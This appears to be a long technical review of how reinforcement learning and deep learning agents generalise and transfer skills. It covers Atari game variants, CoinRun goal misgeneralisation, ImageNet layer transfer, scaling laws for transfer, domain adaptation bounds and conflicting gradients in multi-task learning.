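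Kansky and colleagues' results suggest that giving agents objects instead of pixels should help. It did help when colours changed. An agent that saw objects as plain, colourless shapes scored 96 in Boxing both before and after the player turned red. But the same type of agent dropped from 33 to 0 in Freeway when the cars stopped. Knowing where the cars are isn't enough if the policy has only dealt with moving ones.

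Researchers were still using such tests in late 2026. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluated agents on altered versions of 13 Atari games. *JAXtari* (2026) provides Atari games with editable code, so experimenters can change the rules without modifying the console's memory.

### Atari's own variants

Many Atari games came with variants that players could select with switches on the console. Designers created these variants to entertain and challenge people, so they weren't chosen to make AI systems fail. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN on the basic versions of four games for 50 million frames and tested it on nine variants.

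After training on the basic version of Freeway, DQN scored 15.8 on a version that differs only in that some cars speed up and slow down. That is about half the 29.9 it reached by training on that version from scratch. In another version, with faster and thicker traffic, it scored 0.2, while an agent that always repeats the single best action scores 5.0. DQN's scores on the harder traffic first rose during training on the basic game and then fell, which suggests that its later improvements were specific to the basic game.

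The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on each variant for another 50 million frames, starting some runs from ordinary weights and others from weights produced by regularised training. Regularised training discourages memorisation by randomly switching off parts of the network and penalising large weights.

| Variant | No further training | Fine-tuned, ordinary weights | Fine-tuned, regularised weights | From scratch, 50 million frames | From scratch, 100 million frames |
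|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: faster, thicker traffic | 0.2 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Freeway: cars change speed | 15.8 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
| Breakout: hidden bricks | 43 | 69 | 96 | 68 | 55 |
| Hero: starts at level 5 | 82 | 497 | 4,105 | 1,425 | 5,027 |
| Hero: starts at a later level still | 34 | 93 | 211 | 326 | 324 |

In heavy Freeway traffic, DQN scored almost nothing at first, but its weights were a far better starting point than random ones, as the rescaled weights were in Pratt's experiments. In Hero, a game about rescuing trapped miners, weights trained without regularisation made learning worse than starting from scratch, which is negative transfer. Regularised weights helped in the version that starts at level 5, but only if the frames used for source training aren't counted. An agent trained on that version for all 100 million frames did better on average,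 although the results varied a lot between runs.

A larger study, *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022), used every variant of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway, 72 versions in all. The researchers trained an expert from scratch on each version for 200 million steps. They then tested the expert for each basic game on the variants, both immediately and after 10 million steps of fine-tuning. They also trained networks from scratch for 10 million steps to check how much of any gain came from the old weights.

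Fine-tuning beat both immediate transfer and the short training from scratch in most cases. Immediate transfer usually scored well below the experts, but its scores were seldom negligible, and it beat them in some timed versions of Breakout. These results are more encouraging than HackAtari's. One likely reason is that Rusu and colleagues included every variant, whereas the 15 variants in the comparison with people were ones that most agents handled badly. The two studies also used different algorithms and standards of comparison.

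When Rusu and colleagues tested every expert on every version of its game, experts trained on other variants often transferred better than the one trained on the basic game. Picking at random among the three best sources for each target gave a median of over 40% of the experts' scores in all three games. However, finding those sources takes extra play on the target, and the study did not offer an efficient way to find them.

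### What varied training can fix

When agents fail on new levels of the same game, the cause is largely that their training was too uniform, and more variety largely fixes the problem. Besides adding levels, Cobbe and colleagues tested ways to improve agents trained on only 500 CoinRun levels. They covered random patches of the screen with random colours, a form of data augmentation, and tried several kinds of regularisation. In other runs, they replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. All of these methods improved play on new levels, and those that added randomness to the agent's actions helped most. Combining augmentation with regularisation added only a little, perhaps because they address the same weakness.

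Varying the training levels can also fix the problem of the moved coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. The mazes required more variety, as agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

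In these cases, though, the researchers varied the same thing during training that they later changed. Whether the training levels differ in that respect matters more than how many there are. The agent in *CoinRun* had trained on 100,000 different levels and still did little better than random rightward moves, because the coin was at the end of every training level.

Changes of appearance are probably the easiest to cover in training, because a developer can generate any number of them automatically and the best move stays the same in each. *PlayTrain* (2026), which uses language models to write games for training agents, treats these changes as a separate category. Its jungle version of Frostbite, for example, has the same rules as the Arctic original.

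Rule changes are harder to handle because the best move may change. CoinRun and Procgen provide little evidence on this, since their standard tests use the same rules as training. Before fine-tuning, regularisation did little to help Farebrother and colleagues' agents. In Freeway with heavy traffic, it raised DQN's score from 0.2 to 5.8, barely more than the 5.0 from repeating one action, and in Breakout with hidden bricks, the score fell from 43 to 31. A typical Atari agent also sees only the last four frames, so if its weights are fixed, it has nowhere to store information about a new rule.

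Developers could also vary the rules during training, but they would have to guess which rules might change. Training on each change separately might not be enough either, because Rusu and colleagues found that the effect of one modification depended strongly on which others accompanied it. And once agents have trained on a variant, it no longer tests how they handle surprises. Blüml and colleagues expect this to become a problem for HackAtari if developers start tuning their agents to its changes.

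## Moving a trained network to another task in images, text and games

Weights learned on one task can give training on another a useful start even when the agent fails on the new task before further training, as in Farebrother and colleagues' experiments with heavy traffic in the Atari game Freeway. Researchers have run similar tests between less similar tasks, moving networks from one set of photographs to another, from English to computer code, and from one Atari game to another. Reusing weights has helped fairly dependably with images and text, especially when there is little data for the target task. Results between games are much more mixed, and many networks did worse than they would have if trained from scratch.

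### Copying and freezing layers

The standard experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers train a network on the source task.
2. They copy some of its layers, starting with the one nearest the input, into a new network. The other layers get random weights.
3. They either freeze the copied layers, so that further training cannot change them, or leave them free to change, which is fine-tuning.
4. They train the new network on the target task.
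5. They compare it with a network of the same design that learned the target task from scratch.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, used this method to test which layers of an image network are useful for other images. They randomly split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied one to seven layers from one network and trained the rest on the other half's images. A network trained from scratch on half the categories classified 62.5% of test images correctly.

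The first two layers transferred almost perfectly, even when frozen. Accuracy dropped slightly with three frozen layers and further with four to seven. The first layer of an image network nearly always learns to detect edges and patches of colour, whatever the pictures show, so it suits almost any set of photographs.

Specialisation of the later layers explains only part of the loss in performance when they are transferred. In a control experiment, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from a network, froze them, and retrained the remaining layers on the same images. Networks with three to six frozen layers did worse than the original because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the first round of training, and retraining the upper layers alone could not restore that arrangement. In transfer to a new task, separating these co-adapted layers caused most of the loss when three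 to five layers were copied, while specialisation caused most of it when six or seven were copied.

Transfer also worked less well when the source and target tasks were less alike. Another split put man-made objects in one half of the categories and natural ones in the other. With the most layers frozen, accuracy fell 25 percentage points below training from scratch, compared with 8 points for the random split. Layers trained on the dissimilar half still worked much better than frozen random layers. With three or more frozen random layers, the network did no better than chance.

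Fine-tuning removed these losses when the halves were random. The fine-tuned networks beat those trained from scratch by 1.6 points on average, and by 2.1 if at least five layers came from the source. Their longer total training doesn't explain the gain, because networks trained for the same extra time on their original images improved by only about 0.2 points.

### Training from scratch for longer

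By 2018, most systems for finding objects in photographs started from ImageNet weights. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested whether this was necessary. They used COCO, a dataset that requires a system to draw a box around each object and name it. Systems are scored from 0 to 100 on average precision, which depends on both finding the objects and placing the boxes accurately.

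After 180,000 training steps on COCO, a pretrained network scored 40.3 and one trained from scratch scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the pretrained network scored 41.1 and the other 41.3, so pretraining saved time but did not improve the final result. The researchers then repeated the comparison with fewer COCO images.

| COCO training images | Best score, pretrained | Best score, from scratch |
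|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 10,000 images, the network trained from scratch still caught up, but it needed 220,000 steps where the pretrained network needed 60,000. With 3,500 or fewer, it did much worse however long it trained. The settings in these smaller tests favoured the pretrained network, but choosing the best settings for training from scratch on 1,000 images only raised the score to 5.4. Pretraining can still help with more than 10,000 images. On PASCAL VOC, which has 15,000 training images but far fewer labelled objects in each, the pretrained network scored 82.7 and the network trained from scratch scored 77.6.

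Kaiming He and colleagues also point out that such comparisons usually don't count the source training. Pretraining on ImageNet goes through more than a million images about a hundred times. A network trained from scratch on COCO sees far fewer images in total than a pretrained one, even if it trains on COCO for three times as many steps.

Yosinski and colleagues found a lasting gain from pretraining with about 645,000 target images, while He and colleagues found none with 118,000, which is surprising if pretraining helps most when data is scarce. The most likely reason is that Yosinski and colleagues' source and target were the same kind of task, whereas He and colleagues went from classifying ImageNet photographs to COCO, which also requires locating objects precisely. Pretraining helped least on the measures that depend most on position, and training from scratch scored about a point higher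 when boxes had to be very accurate.

### How much data pretraining saves

For text, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, worked out how much target data pretraining is worth. They pretrained language models on English text and fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python. Then they asked how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They call this quantity the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that a simple formula describes it when Python is scarce:

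D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of weights in the model, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and word position. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, this gives:

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 142 million characters

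Pretraining on English was therefore worth about 475 times the Python data used in fine-tuning. In the paper's chart of the same case, the figure is closer to 1,000, so the formula is better for rough estimates than for exact predictions.

The advantage shrinks as target data becomes more plentiful. With 3 million characters of Python instead of 300,000, the formula gives a D_T of about 72 times the Python data. Larger models gain more, since ten times as many weights raises D_T by a factor of 2.4. Pretraining on data closer to the target task also helps. When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. For 300,000 characters of Python, this gives a D_T of about 545 million characters, nearly four times as much as pretraining on English alone.

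The English text might have included some Python, which would make transfer look larger than it was. To check, Hernandez and colleagues added Python equal to 0.3% of the text, roughly the amount that would have explained their largest models' performance before fine-tuning. If the text had already contained that much, the addition should have doubled the effective data, but the effective data rose 4.5 times, so most of the original benefit must have come from English.

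The smallest models, with a million weights, did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained if they had more than 100 million characters of Python. Small pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the weights seem to have become too fixed to learn from new data. Pratt saw something similar in 1992 in networks that started from exact copies of old weights. Hernandez and colleagues did little to tune their training settings, and better settings might have prevented the ossification.

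*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) extended this work by varying the amount of pretraining data too. Its formula predicts the loss L from the amounts of pretraining data p and fine-tuning data f:

L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

A, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments, with values unrelated to those in the earlier formula, and E is the loss that training cannot remove. G, the transfer gap, measures how far the source falls short of the target. As p grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but G remains. More pretraining can therefore replace target data if G is close to zero, but a developer eventually has to collect more target data if G is large.

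By 2026, researchers were using such measurements to plan training. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) reports how much training on each of six kinds of medical scan helps with each of the others. Some kinds helped nearly all the others, some gained little from the others, and transfer between two kinds could differ a lot by direction. At one training budget, dividing training according to these measurements gave a loss 31% lower than dividing it equally. The loss was also 51% lower than under a plan that ignored transfer between kinds, although the advantage narrowed when the budget doubled.

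A lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee a predictable gain in what the model can do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed earlier data on how pretraining loss relates to performance on later tasks. A straight line fitted the data closely in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. The theory is also incomplete. Shabanzadeh (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, observes that earlier theoretical work did not specify when transfer makes error fall faster with more data than it would with the source or target data alone. Shabanzadeh addresses this for ridge regression, which is far simpler than a large neural network.

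### From one Atari game to another

Transfer experiments are easy to set up with Atari games because researchers typically shrink every game's screen to the same size. A network trained on one game can therefore take another game's screen as input without modification. Only the output layer, which rates the possible actions, may need replacing.

Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic Deep Multitask and Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to imitate expert players of 13 games. They then removed its output layer and used the remaining weights as the starting weights for a DQN on each of seven other games. The table compares these DQNs with DQNs of the same design that started from random weights.

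| Average score | 5 million frames: from scratch | 5 million frames: with transfer | 10 million frames: from scratch | 10 million frames: with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 203 | 309 | 259 | 311 |
| Video Pinball | 10,383 | 57,114 | 11,893 | 123,337 |
| Star Gunner | 1,508 | 4,000 | 45,322 | 53,642 |
| Krull | 6,754 | 7,277 | 6,005 | 7,835 |
| Road Runner | 26,639 | 23,391 | 31,647 | 31,416 |
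| Gopher | 1,820 | 1,029 | 1,539 | 1,142 |
| Robotank | 21.1 | 16.9 | 34.0 | 23.0 |

Parisotto and colleagues estimate that transfer saved up to 5 million frames in each of Breakout, Video Pinball and Star Gunner, or about four days of computing on their hardware. It slowed learning in Robotank. They suggest that Breakout and Video Pinball benefited because Pong was one of the source games, and all three involve keeping a ball in play with a paddle. Robotank was the only game with a first-person 3D view, so the network may have learned little of use from the source games. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results, and neither explains the gain in Star Gunner.

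The results also depended on the kind of pretraining. In a second version, the network learned to reproduce the experts' internal features as well as their actions. It scored 18,111 in Star Gunner after 3 million frames, which the network trained from scratch did not match until after 8 million. But in Video Pinball this version finished with a score of 26,379, far below the first version's 123,337. The reduction in training also looks smaller if training on the source games is included. The imitation stage alone used 4 million frames for each of 13 games, or 52 million in total, and the experts had to be trained before that.

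Fine-tuning overwrites what a network learned on the source. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, avoided this by freezing the whole source network and placing a new one, which they call a column, beside it. Each layer of the new column receives input from its own previous layer and from the corresponding layer of the old column:

new layer = f(W × previous new layer + U × previous old layer)

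Here f is a simple fixed function, and training adjusts W and U. If the old features are useless, training can shrink U and the new column can learn its own features. Rusu and colleagues tried this on altered versions of Pong, on pairs of different Atari games and on 3D mazes. The Atari pairs used Pong, River Raid and Seaquest as sources and 12 other games, picked at random, as targets. The table gives the median area under the learning curve as a percentage of the area for training from scratch.

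| Method | Versions of Pong | Different Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source network frozen except for output layer | 7% | 21% | 85% |
| Whole source network fine-tuned | 160% | 110% | 112% |
| New column beside frozen source network | 169% | 112% | 115% |
| New column beside frozen random network | 131% | 95% | 108% |

Training only the output layer, a standard approach with ImageNet networks, mostly failed. Full fine-tuning worked well between versions of Pong, but the typical gain between different games was only about 10%. Progressive networks gave positive transfer in eight of the 12 target games and negative transfer in two, while fine-tuning gave positive transfer in five. A frozen random network brought a 31% gain between versions of Pong. Since it contains no knowledge of any game, the gain must have come from something else, perhaps the extra connections. Each figure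 comes from the best three of 25 runs, which may overstate how well all the methods work.

Because the old column stayed intact, the researchers could measure how heavily the new player relied on each of the old column's layers. On a mirror image of Pong, the new player reused the layers that process the picture and relearned the later ones, which relate ball and paddle positions to actions. When it moved from ordinary Pong to a version with visual noise, it also had to relearn some early visual processing. When it moved from the noisy version to the ordinary one, it reused all the visual layers.

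In *Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Objective and Augmentation*, Hsu, Shen and Chen (2018) found that varying an agent's training on the original game helps it adapt when the game's appearance changes. Their Pong agent scored −20.9, almost the worst score possible, when they inverted the colours. An agent trained with the colours inverted 30% of the time learned a noisy version of Pong faster than one trained on the normal screen.

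The paddle moves up and down in Pong but side to side in Breakout, which makes it harder to transfer a trained network between them. In *Domain Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning on the Atari*, Carr, Chli and Vogiatzis (2018) recorded the source agent's internal features during play, along with frames of random play in the target game. Instead of copying the old weights directly, they trained a new network to turn the target frames into features that a second network could not tell apart from the source agent's. The new network also had to keep enough information to reconstruct each frame. Its weights became the starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning.

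An agent initialized this way from Breakout learned Pong about 800,000 samples sooner than one trained from scratch. It levelled off at a lower score, though it still won by 19 points. An agent transferred from Pong to Breakout needed thousands fewer games to reach a decent score than one trained from scratch, and the two finished with about the same score. Carr and colleagues chose these games because they were related, so their results cannot show how often transfer works between arbitrary pairs.

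### Uneven and one-way transfer

In *How Transferable Are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, Tyo and Lipton (2020) ran Yosinski and colleagues' experiment on the Atari games Berzerk, Krull and River Raid. They used Rainbow, an improved DQN with five layers, and copied either two or four layers. The 111 runs took more than 35 days.

The target game mattered most. In Krull, fine-tuning copied layers sped up learning and raised final scores, whichever game the layers came from. In Berzerk, fine-tuned layers made hardly any difference, even when they came from a network that was already expert at Berzerk. In River Raid, every set-up with frozen layers did worse than training from scratch, and fine-tuning narrowed the gap but produced no benefit. Transfer could also work in only one direction, as when layers from Berzerk helped with Krull but not the reverse.

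One network kept four layers from a River Raid expert and had only to relearn the output layer. Training never recovered the expert's level of play, although weights that would have done so existed, since the expert had used them. A failed transfer may therefore be due as much to the training method as to differences between the two games.

In *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, Sabatelli and Geurts (2021) tested many more pairs of games. They used two relatives of DQN, DQV and DDQN, with ten Atari games for each. They took a network trained on each game, gave it a new random output layer, and fine-tuned it on each of the other nine. They measured transfer using Taylor and Stone's transfer ratio, where zero means no effect. The following counts group their results by size.

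| Change in area under the learning curve | DQV (90 pairs) | DDQN (90 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of more than 10% | 23 | 7 |
| Between a 10% loss and a 10% gain | 18 | 53 |
| Loss of more than 10% | 49 | 30 |

With both DQV and DDQN, transfer hurt performance more often than it helped. As in Tyo and Lipton's study, the results depended heavily on the target game. With DQV, every source game helped with Fishing Derby, but none helped with Bank Heist or Pong. The gains in Fishing Derby disappeared with DDQN. The results again depended on the direction of transfer. With DQV, transferring from Boxing to Fishing Derby brought a 55% gain, while the reverse brought an 89% loss.

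How similar two games looked poorly predicted whether transfer would help. Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist are both played in mazes, but DQV lost nearly all its usual reward in Bank Heist when it started from Ms. Pac-Man weights. Starting from Bank Heist weights nearly doubled its total reward in James Bond.

Sabatelli and Geurts built four versions of Catch, a simple game in which the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. One version had a smaller paddle, another had visual noise around the objects, and a third turned the picture upside down. The actions and rewards were the same in all four. DQN could learn every version from scratch, but transfer reduced its total reward in all 12 pairings of versions, by 2% to 49%.

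Sabatelli and Geurts then moved each network back to the game it had learned, again with a new output layer. When they froze the other layers, the agent recovered almost immediately. When they fine-tuned the whole network, it improved faster at first but ended up worse than one trained from scratch in all four versions. In the version with visual noise, it caught only about 80% of the balls, while a network trained from scratch caught nearly all of them. They think the random output layer and the trained layers beneath it fail to adjust to each other. The Atari losses therefore may not mean that the games had nothing useful in common.

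Transfer did help in one version of Catch, which gave a reward only after five catches in a row. An agent starting from scratch almost never received the reward, so it learned nothing. An agent already trained on the ordinary game could earn the reward and improve.

### Board games with a shared description

In Atari experiments, researchers copy weights without knowing what each one does. A shared game description lets them be more selective. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) trained networks by AlphaZero-style self-play in the Ludii system, which by then had more than 500 games.

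To get round the mismatched inputs and outputs that stop AlphaZero's chess network from playing Go, Soemers and colleagues took two steps. First, they used networks that apply the same small set of weights at every point on the board, so a change in the board's size needs no new weights. Second, they matched the inputs. Ludii describes a position with channels, which are much like AlphaZero's input planes. The channel for the first player's pieces means the same thing in Go, Hex and noughts and crosses. If channel i in the source game matches channel j in the target game, the new network copies its weights:

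weights for target channel j = weights for source channel i

For a channel with no match, the weights start at zero in zero-shot tests and at random values if further training will follow. Pieces are harder to match when each player has several types. The program first looks for a piece with the same name, since a knight is usually called a knight in variants of chess. If no name matches, it compares the rules that define the pieces and picks the closest. Transferring a whole player is harder than transferring only its judgement of positions, because the possible moves also need matching.

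Soemers and colleagues report successful transfer in various cases, both zero-shot and with fine-tuning, between variants of a game and between distinct games. Some of the pairs differed in board shape or winning conditions. Their method matches channels only by what each one records, without accounting for differences in the rules. A transferred network can therefore receive the correct positions of the stones in a new game but may still play them in the wrong places, because it learned under different rules.

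### Generated games with identical rules

The largest gain comes from a much simpler setting. Spector and Belongie (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Transfer and Architectural Priors*, wrote a program that generates games on an 8-by-8 grid. The player moves one square at a time and earns 3 points for reaching a target, which ends the game. Some squares add a point, others take one away, and the player loses 3 points for leaving the board. These rules are the same in every game, but the colours change, so red might be the player in one game and a harmful square in the next.

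The researchers built the network in two parts. The first converts the coloured squares into two simpler grids, called reward and attention. The second plans a route using only those grids, so it never deals with colours. For a new game, they froze the planning part and retrained the first part, which has 16 of the network's roughly 1,100 weights. The network reached an average reward of 2 about 50 times faster than it had when learning its first game from scratch.

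Another experiment shows why this saved so much time. Spector and Belongie reset one part of a trained network to random weights, froze the others, and retrained the reset part on the same game. The part that produces the reward grid recovered within 600 steps, but the central planning module never regained its earlier performance. Nearly all the difficult learning was therefore in the planning module, which a new game could reuse.

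The factor of 50 depends on the researchers knowing in advance exactly what would change and designing the network around it. They acknowledge that 16 weights are obviously quicker to learn than 1,100. Nobody had a comparable division for Atari games, where the pictures, controls and rules all change together.

### What the gains have in common

In most of these experiments, transfer helped when the target shared something the copied weights already handled. Photographs share edges and textures, and Python has more in common with other programming languages than with English. Breakout and Video Pinball share a ball and paddle with Pong, and Spector and Belongie's games share all their rules. Similarity alone was not enough, as the losses between versions of Catch show. The training method also has to preserve the useful weights while changing the others, and DQN often failed to do this.

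The sources also differed in breadth. Half of ImageNet covers 500 kinds of object, and Hernandez and colleagues' English text contained 24 billion characters, while a single Atari game shows the same few objects repeatedly. A network can do well at one game with features that are useful nowhere else, which is one reason to pretrain on many games at once.

The amount of target data also matters. In the studies by He and colleagues and by Hernandez and colleagues, pretraining helped most when target data was scarce. A game program can supply as many new frames as researchers are willing to generate, so in games pretraining should mainly speed up learning and is less likely to raise the final score. The version of Catch with rare rewards is an exception, because the agent could play without limit but almost none of that play gave it information about how to improve.

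The evidence from games is also narrow. Tyo and Lipton used three games, as did Carr and colleagues, and even Sabatelli and Geurts covered only a small part of the Atari collection. The game studies date from 2015 to 2021, and most use Deep Q-Networks (DQN), related algorithms or A3C. Sabatelli and Geurts conclude that Deep Q-Networks "barely" transfer, but they limit that conclusion to this family of algorithms.

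The networks were also tiny by later standards. Each column of the progressive networks had three image-processing layers with 12 feature detectors each, followed by one layer of 256 units. Hernandez and colleagues found that larger models gained more from pretraining, and that the models it harmed were small. If game-playing networks behave the same way, the game studies underestimate what larger networks could transfer, but Hernandez and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. The game studies are an even weaker guide to broadly trained language models, which are far larger and can read a new game's instructions.

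## Why skill fails to carry over

Transfer between games often failed even when the source and target looked alike, and in Sabatelli and Geurts' Atari experiments it hurt performance more often than it helped. Part of the explanation is mathematical, since transfer can work only if the two tasks have certain things in common. The rest is that the way networks train can prevent transfer even between tasks that have a lot in common. Most of the evidence comes from networks trained on one game or a handful, and at least one of these problems is much milder in large language models.

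### Tasks with nothing in common

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 sets an outer limit on transfer. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that the theorem covers tasks with two possible answers. Averaged over all such tasks, every learning algorithm gets 50% of unseen examples right.

Suppose an algorithm has learned the labels of some pictures and must now label two new ones as 0 or 1. The right answers could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. If all four are equally likely whatever the earlier labels were, any guess gets both labels right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the remaining case. The algorithm therefore gets one of the two labels right on average, no better than tossing a coin.

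If every target task is equally likely regardless of the source task, nothing learned from the source can improve the average result on the target. So transfer requires the source and target to share some structure, and no system can beat chance across all conceivable tasks.

The theorem has little bearing on real tasks because it assumes that all possible tasks are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that under this assumption, training data provides no evidence about unseen examples. The theorem therefore rules out ordinary learning as much as transfer, even though ordinary learning plainly works.

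Goldblum and colleagues measured the structure in data by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Nearly all possible data is patternless, since at most one string of bits in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. Real datasets are far more compressible. The researchers also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised to new examples, although the images had no spatial structure.

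Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real tasks share enough structure for one kind of network to learn many of them. This is a weaker claim than saying that skill transfers between tasks, since one design can suit many games, as DQN's did, even if the weights learned in one game don't help in another.

### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how badly a model trained on one task can do on another. Their theorem covers sorting inputs into two classes, as when a spam filter trained on one person's email has to work on someone else's:

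target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + joint error

The source error is the model's error rate on the source task. The divergence measures how much the source and target inputs differ, based on how often models of this type disagree about them. Any two such models disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs, and half the divergence is the largest gap between those shares for any pair. The joint error is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that a single model of this type can achieve. The full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty in estimating the divergence from a limited sample.

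The proof compares the trained model with the best joint model. Wherever the trained model is wrong on the target, either the joint model is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most half the divergence, and on the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

Take a source error of 0.02, half the divergence at 0.30 and a joint error of 0.40:

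0.02 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.72

The model could be wrong on up to 72% of target inputs, while tossing a coin would be wrong on about 50%, so the guarantee is almost worthless. This is only the worst case. The actual error might be 5%, but we can't conclude that from these three numbers. If half the divergence were 0.05 and the joint error 0.03, the bound would be 0.10, which is a useful guarantee.

More practice on the source task would hardly help. Cutting the source error to zero only lowers the bound from 0.72 to 0.70. Some training on the target helps more. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse a learner that minimises a weighted average of its errors on the two tasks. If the target has weight α, the target error exceeds this average by at most

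(1 − α) × (½ × divergence + joint error)

With equal weights, that is 0.35 in the example instead of 0.70. The drawback of a high α is that a small target sample gives an unreliable estimate of the error. In a sentiment classification test, intermediate weights did better than using either task's data alone or counting every example equally.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to game-playing agents, because they usually have more than two actions and their choices affect what they see next. It is still a useful guide to what can go wrong. The two tasks may have different inputs, or they may require different responses to the same input.

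### One game does not reward general features

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, asks how a learner could find out what a group of tasks has in common. The model assumes an "environment" of related tasks, such as recognising each character in a script. The learner draws several at random and looks for features that suit all of them. Baxter warns that whatever it extracts from a single task is likely to be specific to that task.

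For a neural network that learns shared features, the number of examples needed for each task grows in proportion to

a + b/n

Here n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and b measures the complexity of the possible feature sets. Suppose a is 100 and b is 10,000 (invented figures that ignore constant factors). One task alone would need about 10,100 examples, but with 100 tasks each would need about 200, because examples from every task help find the features they share.

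The number of tasks also has to be large, and it grows in proportion to b. Baxter's general theorem requires more than 53,000 tasks to guarantee that average error on new tasks is within 0.1 of the error on the training tasks. That number is sufficient but not necessary, so real learners may need far fewer. Baxter cites an experiment in which a similarity measure trained on 400 Japanese characters was then successfully used to learn 2,600 others.

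The guarantee also covers only the average error across new tasks. If that average is 0.05, as many as one in ten tasks could still have an error of 0.5 or more. The guarantee holds only if the new tasks come from the same environment as the old ones. In a small navigation experiment in *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025), agents adapted better to unseen tasks after training on an even spread of tasks than after training on a partial or biased selection.

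Transfer is hardest for an agent trained on only one game. Features that would be useful in other games bring it no extra reward, so training doesn't favor them over shortcuts. The moved-coin experiment isolates this cause and tests the remedy. Varying only the coin's position during training made agents much better at going for the coin.

### The same screen can call for different actions

The joint error can be high even when two games look identical. Suppose two games have the same screens and the same two buttons, but the correct button differs on 40% of the screens. On each of those screens, a model that sees only the screen must be wrong in one of the games. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least 40%, however well it is trained.

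Real games have less extreme versions of this problem. For example, the same joystick movement may steer in one game and do nothing in another. Spector and Belongie's generated games isolate the effect of changing what colours mean, but their remedy was specific to those games, since it retrained only the weights that interpreted colours.

A more general remedy is to tell the network which game it is playing. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a model that learned eight Atari games at once. Labelling the game sped up early learning on the simpler games but brought little lasting benefit on the harder ones. Perhaps the network could already recognise most games from the screen, so confusing them was not its main problem. A label would be even less useful to a network trained on one game, because it has never had to respond to a different label.

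### Conflicting gradients

When one network learns two games, an update that improves its play in one can make it worse in the other. A gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Consider a network with just two weights, whose gradient is (1, 2) for game A and (2, −1.5) for game B. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives

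(1 × 2) + (2 × −1.5) = −1

A negative dot product means the gradients conflict. A gradient step on A's loss with step size 0.1 lowers the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 0.2. This reduces A's loss by about 0.5 but raises B's by about 0.1.

Conflict between gradients can be harmless. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that it does damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. If the two gradients above are added, the joint step lowers both losses. But if B's gradient is a tenth as large, A's gradient dominates and B's loss goes up. Where the loss curves sharply, these estimates hold only for very small steps, so the network may gain less on A than estimated and lose more on B.

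Yu and colleagues' remedy, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them:

new g_A = g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) × g_B

The dot stands for the product calculated above, and |g_B|² is the product of g_B with itself. The same formula, with A and B swapped, adjusts B's gradient. If the product of g_A and g_B isn't negative, PCGrad changes neither gradient. The table applies PCGrad to the example.

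| Step of size 0.1 | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| For A alone | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| For A and B together | −0.4 | −0.525 |
| Together, with B's gradient a tenth as large | −0.49 | +0.004 |
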